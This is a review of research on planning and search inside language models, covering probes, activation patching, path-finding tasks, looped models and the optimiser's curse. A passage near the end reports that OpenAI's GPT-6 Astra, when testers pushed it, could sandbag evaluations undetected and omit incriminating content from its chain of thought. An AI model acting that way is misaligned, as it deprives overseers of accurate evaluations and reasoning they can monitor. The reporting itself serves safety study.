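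The evidence for search is weaker. The model represented two candidate rhymes at once, and removing the preferred one made it use the other, as expected from a search. But a search would also have to score each word by examining it, perhaps by checking whether a sensible line about a hungry person could end with it. The experiment didn't identify a step that does this. The model could instead rank the rhymes in a single calculation, as an image classifier ranks its labels, and suppressing the top word would still promote the second.

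### Choosing between "a" and "an"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turns the idea behind the Haiku experiment into a definition of planning with two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write a context that the word fits into. The conditions require causation because a probe can often predict later words even when no planning is needed. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict the next several numbers from its activations, but the model only has to add two each time.

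One study tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it names the profession. Most of the correct answers take "a". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose it, while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In a similar task, the models had to say how many dogs were left. Some models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

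Transcoders showed that features for the planned word, such as "accountant", were active before the model chose the article. When the correct article was "an", setting these features to zero made it less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which the model favours anyway. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also had these features, but fewer were active when those models made mistakes.

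The "accountant" feature seems to raise the score of "an" largely through other features that select the article, rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much smaller. The larger models therefore look ahead and plan by this definition, though usually only by a word or two. The experiment doesn't test for search, because Hanna and Ameisen followed one planned word and didn't examine whether the model compared "accountant" with "bookkeeper".

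The same models did much less planning when they wrote couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. It typically didn't prepare a rhyme until near the end of the second line, when features that detect an approaching line ending made it attend back to the last word of the first line and copy its sound.

Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which indicates forward planning. To test backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without this steering, and had the steered model complete both. If the model had written the steered lines to suit the new rhyme, those lines should have led to it more often, but the model produced the new rhyme about equally often from both.

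Hanna and Ameisen found some planning over short phrases, such as features for "night" that become active before the model writes "in the night". These features were rare in the couplets. The models used different mechanisms for different tasks, and Hanna and Ameisen think models acquire planning piecemeal, learning it first where it most reduces their training error. This is some evidence against a single general-purpose planner in models of this size.

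Ordinary training may do little to encourage planning. A model that fails to predict "an" during training still receives "an" as input before it predicts "accountant", so its mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own words.

### Stored rhymes and used rhymes

Maar and colleagues concluded that all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, plan their rhymes. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations over first lines with each ending and subtracted one average from the other. To steer the second line, they added 1.5 times this difference at a single position near the end of a new first line. Without steering, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards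 words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In a test of backward planning, each model had to complete second lines that were missing their last word, without seeing the first line. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words before the rhyme tended to lead to it.

The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the threshold of 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen's threshold is the size at which a model reliably chooses the right article without help. Maar and colleagues tested whether an intervention could shift a model's output at all. Their completion test also hides the first line, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's model could still see it. The start of a second line may make its ending predictable partly because the two lines share a topic, so above-chance completion is weaker evidence of planning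 than a line that changes to suit a newly planned word.

The position of the intervention also matters. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares interventions at the last word of the first line with interventions at the line break after it. Editing the activations at the last word is close to changing the word the model has read, so even a model that improvises would respond, because it attends to that word when it needs a rhyme. An effect at the line break would be better evidence that the model had planned ahead.

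Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break. In all three model families they studied, the probes did better on larger models. The models didn't store later words this way in ordinary text, where a probe for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

They then used activation patching to find out whether the models relied on this information. For example, they took a line ending in "fright" and replaced its activations at one position with those from the same line ending in "fear". A successful patch led to a continuation such as "and hoped that someone would appear". The percentages below are the share of continuations that switched to the new rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at that position:

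| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B, the largest Gemma tested, relied on the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, the position that controls the rhyme changes from the last word to the line break. Most of this transfer runs through five attention heads. Patching only the path through these heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing all the activations at the line break in the most effective layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

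The other models had the information at the line break but didn't use it. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough. They also note that the patch might control the rhyme only because they inserted it, and that further tests are needed to show whether Gemma-3-27B normally reads the rhyme from the line break.

The experiment is evidence that one model prepares a rhyme before it writes the second line, but it doesn't show that the model searches, or even that it has already picked a word. The model could store only the sound "-ight" and pick "night", "light" or "sight" when it reaches the end of the line.

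### Two plans at once

Code offers another test, because a program often has to begin in a way that suits its ending. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, counted a feature as planning if it met two criteria. First, the logit lens had to show that the feature pointed towards a later token. Second, weakening the feature early on had to change the next token and at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. If the feature mattered only just before the later token appeared, they classified the model as improvising.

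Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, completed the couplet about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No features met both criteria. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model improvised on a task where Haiku had planned.

Researchers found planning in 13 of 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve, and improvisation in 11. They couldn't assign the other 36 to either. In one planning case, the model had to write Python code to sort pairs of school subjects and marks by mark. Python counts from 0, so the code refers to the mark, the second item in each pair, as item 1. When the model was about to write a comma after the name of the list, a feature for "1" was already active. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead of adding the instruction to sort by item 1, and the program failed its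 test.

These results come from a version of the model trained to follow instructions. The base version, which lacks that training, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had two competing plans for calculating tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. It had features for the "2" in the correct formula, n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and for the minus sign in a wrong one, 1 + 2(n−1). The base model used the wrong formula, which gives 5 instead of 10 for a pyramid with three layers, but it switched to the correct one when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features.

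This result is one of the closest to a search in ordinary language models. The model contained the beginnings of two alternative formulas, and weakening one led the model to use the other, much as rival routes compete in the Sokoban network. But the experiment doesn't show that the model evaluated either formula. In the instruction-trained version, the earliest feature for the "2" was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. The model could hardly have compared formulas that early, so the feature may reflect a learned association between the description and the formula.

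*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined small models trained to find paths, and measured how much information their activations carried about correct branches they had not taken. On short paths, the activations of a model trained on next-token prediction carried 7.6 times as much information about these branches as about unrelated decoys. On long paths, where the model was right only 60% of the time, the ratio fell to 1.45. The models therefore carry information about more than one candidate. Like a probe, though, this measure cannot show whether a model scores the branches or uses the information to choose.

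### Finding a path on a star graph

Path-finding tasks make it easier to control how much planning a problem requires. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star graphs, in which several branches of equal length extend from a central source. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the source and a target at the end of one branch. In a single forward pass, it has to name the first node on the way to the target.

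Suppose the source is 7 and there are three branches with three nodes each:

- 7, 2, 9, 4
- 7, 5, 1, 8
- 7, 3, 6, 0

If the target is 8, the answer is 5. The model receives only nine pairs in random order, such as 6–0, 5–1 and 7–3. Each of the source's three neighbours has two connections, so nothing nearby distinguishes the right one, and guessing among them works a third of the time.

The model could solve the problem by working forwards along all the branches at once. From 2, 5 and 3, it reaches 9, 1 and 6, and then 4, 8 and 0. Only the branch that starts with 5 reaches the target. This is a search because the model follows three candidates and selects one based on where each leads.

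Working backwards from the target is easier because there is only one path to follow. The target, 8, is connected only to 1, whose other neighbour is 5, and 5 is connected to the source. The model follows that path and never considers the other branches. Xu and colleagues call this backtracking, although the model never has to abandon a failed branch. Working backwards requires several steps of planning but no comparison of candidates, so solving a star graph doesn't show that a model searches.

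The evidence points to the backward method. In a small transformer that solved graphs with at least three branches, attention concentrated on the correct path, moving from the target towards the source. In transformers that failed, attention spread about evenly across the branches. With only two branches, the pattern was unclear, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the network may follow one branch and choose the other if the first doesn't reach the target. These attention patterns are only indirect evidence, since the researchers didn't intervene on them.

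### How many steps models discover

Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs of one depth at a time and gave it feedback only on the final answer. They counted a depth as solved if the model did clearly better than chance for at least one number of branches:

| Model | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 4 |
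| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 |

Qwen3-32B is about 20,000 times larger than the small transformer, which has 1.6 million parameters, but it planned only two steps deeper. Size helped more with the number of branches. The small transformer could not solve graphs with ten branches even at depth three, whereas Qwen2.5-7B solved them perfectly.

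The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger models, because the small transformer trained on 100,000 examples, the 32-billion-parameter models on 2,000 and GPT-4o on only 100. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would raise the limit much, because extra data didn't help the open models and performance fell from near perfect to chance when the graphs became one step deeper. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, so its result is a lower bound.

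Models could carry out more steps than they could discover through training. Some models trained on depth five still beat chance at depth eight, although models trained directly on depths six to eight never did. With feedback only on the final answer, a model gets no credit for tracing five steps of a six-step path correctly, so training doesn't guide it towards the full procedure. The models' mistakes on deeper graphs also suggest that they had learned a step-by-step procedure. In Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of wrong answers named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first, as if the model had traced back from the target and stopped too soon.

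Training on a mix of easy and hard problems removes much of the difficulty. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers this way, and according to Xu and colleagues, the models achieved near-perfect results on problems requiring at least 15 steps of look-ahead in one forward pass. A model that has learned to trace a short path only needs to repeat the operation to trace a longer one. The limit of three to seven steps therefore reflects what models discover from sparse feedback rather than what a transformer can compute.

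These transformers merged paths. Each node's representation stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each merge of these sets can double the distance covered. If the connections in the example all point away from the source, node 5 first stores node 1, and node 1 stores node 8. After one merge, node 5 stores both 1 and 8. Four merges can cover 16 steps.

Path merging could be a genuine search. If the network works out the set of nodes reachable from each neighbour of the source, then picks the neighbour whose set contains the target, it is giving each of several candidates a yes-or-no score based on where it leads and choosing by that score. Researchers found the sets by examining the network, but this account of the final choice is an inference. The transformers had more difficulty learning as the graphs grew, and making the transformers larger didn't help.

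Training data can also determine whether a model learns an algorithm or a heuristic. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the simpler task of deciding whether two nodes are connected in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this task when the longest shortest path in the graph is at most 3^L steps, or 27 steps for three layers. The model learns the algorithm when trained on graphs within this limit, but larger graphs push it towards a cruder rule based on how many connections each node has. Standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when their training data was restricted to graphs within the limit.

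This adds a condition to the compression argument. Even if a search has a short description, training may not favour it when many of the training problems are too deep for the model to solve that way. Ordinary text may contain many such problems, since it was not selected to suit a model's number of layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* describes large trained models as appearing to use approximate, heuristic search, but its proofs concern an exact procedure and don't establish this.

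### A model that repeats its layers

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that a single forward pass therefore cannot run a search whose number of steps grows without limit as problems get harder.

Looped models relax this limit. Unlike a standard transformer, they run some of their layers repeatedly before producing a token, so they can apply the same learned operation many times. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies one such model, Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it can repeat, and two closing layers. With 30 repetitions, the input passes through 124 layers, although the model stores only eight.

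The design also makes intermediate results easier to read. The number of repetitions varied at random during training, so the closing layers learned to produce an answer from the state after any repetition. Cui and Ye could stop the model after each repetition and see the answer it would have given. These readings are exact, unlike those of the logit lens.

The model answered 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each, which were reordered 25 times to cancel out any preference for a position. At first, the model usually spread its probability roughly evenly across the options. One option then became the most likely, and the model either stayed with it or switched to another. When asked what starfish are classified as, it first favoured "fish" and later changed to "echinoderm".

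Cui and Ye counted a switch as backtracking if one option led for at least three steps and another later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of these switches, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. The new answer was correct in 52% of them.

The model was 34% more accurate when it backtracked than when it didn't. If this is a relative difference, its accuracy without backtracking was about 39% (0.52/1.34). The comparison doesn't prove that backtracking improved accuracy, because the questions on which the model backtracked may have differed in other ways.

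The model also took longer on harder choices. When the wrong options were plausible, its probabilities kept changing for 54% more steps than when those options were obviously unrelated to the question. Elsewhere, Cui and Ye describe the same result as a 54% reduction for easy options, which would be a larger effect. When none of the options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 steps.

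Cui and Ye call this a structured search, and it resembles one in several ways, with multiple candidates, scores that change over time and a final choice of the highest. But the question supplies the candidates, and any model that answers multiple-choice questions assigns a probability to each option. The probabilities could change because the model repeatedly improves one overall interpretation of the question, without examining the options separately. The top-ranked option can also change without a loop, as the chess network's top-ranked move does from layer to layer. Cui and Ye didn't alter the model's activations to test whether it scores each option.

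*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports similar interventions on other models, which feed an internal state back into themselves in a loop instead of writing out each step. These models solved symbolic reasoning problems and received no worked solutions during training. In one model, the intermediate states carried partial results of a forward search, which later steps reused and transformed. This is stronger evidence than a record of changing probabilities, because the researchers altered the states and observed the effects. However, according to the paper, patterns resembling parallel search can also appear in models without a loop, so the pattern alone doesn't show that a model is using its loop to search.

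## Search written out in the chain of thought

A standard language model can't repeat its layers as Huginn-0125 does, but writing also lets it do more steps of computation. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 80,000 layer updates in sequence.

Once a model has written a result as a token, later passes can use it from the first layer on. Through attention alone, a result that first appears in layer 60 is available to later passes only from layer 61 on. The model can therefore use the text to store the candidates and scores of a search. On the road map used earlier, it could write that the route through B and D is 10 km and the route through B alone is 11 km, then read both numbers and pick the smaller.

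Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, if the transformer's vectors grow slightly with the length of the input. Intuitively, the transformer can write down the output of one gate at each step. In experiments, chain of thought let transformers with few layers solve tasks such as repeated squaring, where each step needs the result of the previous one. Without it, transformers needed many layers or failed.

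These proofs show what a transformer could compute with the right weights. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that writing more steps lets transformers solve harder problems, but it cautions that such results don't show that training teaches a model to use the steps well. The small models in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* still had difficulty with larger graphs when they wrote out their search.

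Developers can also teach a model to write searches. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists several projects that do this. Stream of Search turns depth-first and breadth-first searches into training text, and ASTRO converts tree searches into reasoning that includes mistakes and recoveries. A model trained this way will produce text that looks like a search, but it may have learned the style without using the comparisons it writes out to choose its answer.

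### Choosing with and without writing

An early informal experiment shows how behaviour alone can help separate written selection from internal selection. A researcher gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo lists such as this one:

- A. (2, [3, 2, 1])
- B. (0, [2, 1, 3])
- C. (1, [2, 3, 1])

The first number in each pair is a position in the list beside it, counting from 0. The three pairs therefore give the digits 1, 2 and 3. The task is a very small search for the pair with the largest digit, and the answer is C.

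Both models did best when they could explain their reasoning before answering. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-3.5-turbo failed, and GPT-4-turbo had some success only if the instructions came before the list. When the instructions come first, a model can work out each digit as it reads the pair, and then only has to compare the results. Otherwise, it reads every pair before it reaches the instructions and has to score all the candidates over the last few tokens, which may require a separate copy of the scoring circuit for each one.

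The researcher ran the experiment in a day, with untuned prompts and models that are now old. GPT-4-turbo also did nearly as badly at working out a single digit when the instructions came last, so it may have failed at scoring the pairs rather than choosing between them. Its success is also ambiguous, because the winning digit is 3 in all the three-pair examples the researcher published, and a model could have looked for a 3 without comparing the pairs. The test would be more informative if the largest possible digit were often missing.

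### How much is fixed before writing begins

If a model had already worked out its answer before it started writing, a search in the text would be redundant. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this by training probes on activations from throughout the chain of thought to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning.

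One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The model can see the whole sequence before it begins to count, so it could in principle already know the answer. But after the smaller model had counted all but the last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of only 51%, about the same as guessing. After the last digit, the probability rose to 97%. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 51% to 94%. A probe can miss information that is present, but the models also did little better than chance when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning first.

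The results differed for questions that mainly require knowledge. On CommonsenseQA (everyday multiple-choice questions) and MMLU (school and university subjects), probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. These early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning, so Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression rather than the result of a hidden plan.

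The early signal was still useful. When the probe was confident within the first five tokens, the researchers made Qwen3-32B answer immediately. This skipped the reasoning for 16.2% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 12.4% of the MMLU questions, but none of the counting problems. Average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

The models' internal states also seemed to contain little information about the path they would take. In the smaller model, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally declined after that. Predictions of the total length were reliable only on tasks where it depends directly on input length. This fits the short planning distances that researchers have found within a forward pass. On problems with many dependent steps, the models evidently work out the answer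 as they write.

### Search trees in written reasoning

The reasoning that models write while playing a game can explicitly name candidate moves. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. The researchers chose this game partly because it probably appears less often in training data than chess, which makes it harder for models to rely on memory.

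The tournament had 27 entrants, some of them the same model at different reasoning settings. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Full reasoning was available for only 14 entrants, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic provide summaries instead. This left 9,696 pieces of reasoning to analyse.

GPT-5 converted each piece of reasoning into a tree. The first level contains the moves the player considered making, the second contains the opponent's possible replies, and so on. For example, if a model considered playing on square X or W, and wrote that the opponent might answer X with Y or Z, the tree would have X and W on the first level, with Y and Z below X. GPT-5 had to leave out any move that the model had not explicitly considered. A person also transcribed 140 pieces of reasoning by hand, and 75% of GPT-5's trees matched the manual versions exactly. The others typically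 differed by a single move.

Players that wrote larger trees tended to win more often. GPT-OSS-120B played at medium and high reasoning effort, and it wrote larger trees and won more games at high effort. Since the weights were the same, the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement, although it may have helped in ways other than adding moves to the tree.

Breadth, the number of first moves a player considered, was more closely related to winning than depth, the number of moves it looked ahead. Once the researchers accounted for breadth, depth no longer predicted the win rate. But breadth and depth tended to rise together, and 14 entrants are too few to separate their effects with much confidence.

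### Do the deeper moves affect the choice?

Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of the tree best predicted the move a player made. They scored board positions with a formula that counts patterns such as three pieces in a row, and fitted its weights to each player's moves. They compared two main ways of using the scores. A myopic rule uses only the score of the position immediately after each candidate move. A full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move best for itself.

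Suppose a player considers two moves, and the positions after them score 5 and 3. Its reasoning also notes that the opponent's best reply would reduce the first score to −4 and the second to 2. The myopic rule chooses the first move and the full-tree rule chooses the second. A third rule mixes the two:

value = (1 − γ) × score now + γ × value after the best reply.

The mixed rule is the myopic rule when γ = 0 and the full-tree rule when γ = 1. In the example, it switches to the second move when γ exceeds 0.25.

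For all 13 players with enough data, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule did, and the best value of γ was close to zero. Only the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree rule was right on 512. The researchers repeated the analysis with a more general scoring formula, in case the first was unsuited to deeper positions. The myopic rule still did better for every player, but three players now had values of γ between 0.21 and 0.44, so they may have given deeper moves some weight.

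To test cause and effect, the researchers deleted parts of three models' reasoning and made the models choose again. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so the models could not repeat it.

| Other text removed | Share of moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| The longest analysis of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
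| Analysis of the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only the player's own first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but with deeper paragraphs put back as well | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The written analysis therefore affects the choice, but the deeper paragraphs add almost nothing once the shallow ones are restored. However, a shallow paragraph may contain a verdict, such as that a move looks strong, which the model reached by analyzing the opponent's replies. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need to reread the deeper analysis, but it doesn't rule out that this analysis influenced the verdict. The better fit of the myopic rule is separate evidence that the deeper analysis had little influence.

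The models also kept their original move in 40% to 68% of cases after all the analysis of it was deleted. They still had the board and any general remarks about threats, which were often enough to produce the same move again. If the search had relied entirely on the written scores, deleting the best candidate's score should usually have led to the runner-up.

A myopic player can still be searching, since it may compare several moves using a shallow evaluator and pick the one with the best score. For players that considered few moves, knowing which moves they considered helped a lot in predicting their choice. This resembles Shah's argument that most of the ability comes from generating the candidates. But part of the effect is automatic, because a choice among three moves is easier to predict than a choice among 25, and the researchers excluded turns on which the chosen move was not in the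 tree.

Human experts appear to play differently. In a 2023 study of the same game, van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead, and that stronger players look further. The language models' deepest lines averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves. For people, a tree-search model predicted moves better than a myopic one. The comparison is imperfect because the study inferred the human trees from the moves people made, whereas the language models' trees contain only what they wrote. The finding also comes from one game and from language models that newer ones have surpassed.

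Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the models' short-sightedness. Attention may be poor at carrying values back through a tree scattered over a long text, or the models may have learned to respond to immediate threats. Ignoring deep lines could also be sensible if the models often make mistakes in them. A model that gets each move right 80% of the time gets all the moves in a four-move line right only 41% of the time.

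### When the text does not show the computation

A model could also write out a comparison after it has effectively settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in *Reasoning Theater*. At many points in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the final answer from the activations, interrupted the model and made it answer, and asked another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

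On MMLU questions, the probe could usually identify the answer near the start, long before the text indicated one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder, graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the reader of the text improved at almost the same rate on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that the model needed the reasoning. The two rates differed more for GPT-OSS-120B. Models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where the probe's prediction changed substantially, but the evidence was inconsistent on whether the backtracking or reconsidering happened at the same point as the change in prediction.

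Other experiments give more reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026) describes a study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. In another study, researchers at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall.

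In a third study, strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. Dots give a model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but a fixed string of them cannot carry a result from the last layer back to the first, so they can replace a chain of thought only where the model needs extra computation more than a written record. This is probably why the evidence varies with task difficulty. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, other researchers have found that reasoning tends to reflect the model's computation when the model needs that reasoning to perform well.

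Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State group, thinks the chain of thought mainly helps a model retrieve something close to the right answer from its training. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects some of the critical research and told Quanta Magazine that failures reported by researchers at Apple no longer occur in models from GPT-5.5 onwards. Outsiders can't easily settle this for the newest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning.

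OpenAI has reported that its models have become harder to monitor. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and therefore thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The findings come mostly from tests in which testers told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can leave out rather than what it usually leaves out.

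Astra may also depend less on writing out its reasoning than earlier models do. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reported that part of the model runs the same layers repeatedly, as Huginn-0125 does. Each repetition adds sequential steps that produce no text, so a model with enough repetitions could compare candidates at length without writing any down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of this design to keep the reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture later.

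## What overfitting looks like in a search

A search relies on scores to choose between candidates, whether it runs in a network's layers, in a chain of thought or in a program around the model. If the evaluator makes mistakes, some candidates score higher than they should, and a rule that picks the highest score will tend to pick one of them. The search has then overfitted, because it chose a candidate partly for an error in its score.

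### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call the basic effect the optimiser's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, credits the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry quotes their simplest example, in which an analyst chooses among three options that are all worth zero. The analyst's estimate of each option is its true value plus a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the analyst picks the option with the highest one. The highest of three such errors is 0.85 on average, so the analyst expects an average of 0.85 from an option worth zero.

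The bias comes from the choice, because an option with a lucky error is more likely to win. It shrinks when the options really differ, since the best one then tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculated how quickly this happens for three options with evenly spaced true values:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
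|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A simulation error led the original paper to report a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1, so the effect is more persistent than first thought.

The winner's score is inflated more when the search considers more options. If the options are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the winner's score is too high on average by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error for 10 options, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

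In most searches the candidates differ in value, so the winning score is partly merit and partly luck. Suppose

score = true value + error,

where the true values and the errors are independent and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5.

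True value and error have the same distribution here, so on average each contributes half of any given score. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 1.8, and the other 1.8 is error. More generally, the share of the score that is real is

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

In this example, each extra candidate still raises the winner's expected true value, from 1.1 with 10 candidates to 2.3 with 1,000. The score rises twice as fast, so the gap between score and true value grows too. The evaluator's errors only make the search less efficient. With a perfect evaluator, the best of 100 candidates would be worth 2.5 on average.

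### When more search makes the choice worse

That result relies on every candidate having errors of the same modest size. Imagine an evaluator that is exactly right about 999 candidates in 1,000 but has a bug that gives the remaining one a score of 10, whatever it is worth. The table compares it with the noisy evaluator above, using the same distribution of true values:

| Candidates (N) | Noisy evaluator: score | Noisy evaluator: true value | Buggy evaluator: score | Buggy evaluator: true value |
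|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

With 100 candidates, the search probably won't encounter the bug, and it does better with the buggy evaluator than with the noisy one. With 10,000, it almost certainly encounters the bug and returns a candidate no better than a random one. The returned candidate's true value peaks when the search covers about 130 candidates, but its score keeps rising as the search grows.

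The buggy evaluator is more accurate on average, with a mean squared error of about 0.1 compared with 1 for the noisy evaluator. But average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a wide search will work, because the result depends on how accurately the evaluator scores the few candidates it ranks highest. The buggy evaluator's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are much more common than a normal distribution would predict.

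In this example the true value of the search's result falls only to the average, because the bug affects good and bad candidates alike. It can fall below the average if errors are largest for unusual candidates and those candidates tend to be bad. If every candidate the bug affected were worth −3, the search over 10,000 candidates would return one worth −3. Many evaluators probably do make their largest errors on unusual candidates, since they learn from ordinary examples and a wide search reaches candidates unlike any of them.

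*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves a similar result for a common arrangement in which a program samples N answers, discards those a safety model rejects and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. Suppose each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being unsafe, passing the safety model by mistake and scoring higher than any safe answer. The program then returns an unsafe answer about 63% of the time when N is 100 and about 99% of the time when N is 500.

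In general, if the wrongly accepted answers have the heavier tail of high reward scores, the chance of returning one approaches certainty as N grows, even when the average errors of both models are tiny. The bounds that Wachi and colleagues derive also show that a larger N makes an unsafe choice less likely when safe answers have the heavier tail.

### Oversearching in rule learning

Researchers encountered this problem long before language models. In the 1990s, many machine learning programs searched for rules of the form "if a customer is under 25 and has missed a payment, predict a default". These programs generated candidate rules, scored them on training data and kept the best. *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning* (Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, 1995) found that searching more extensively produced less accurate predictions on many of the real-world datasets it studied.

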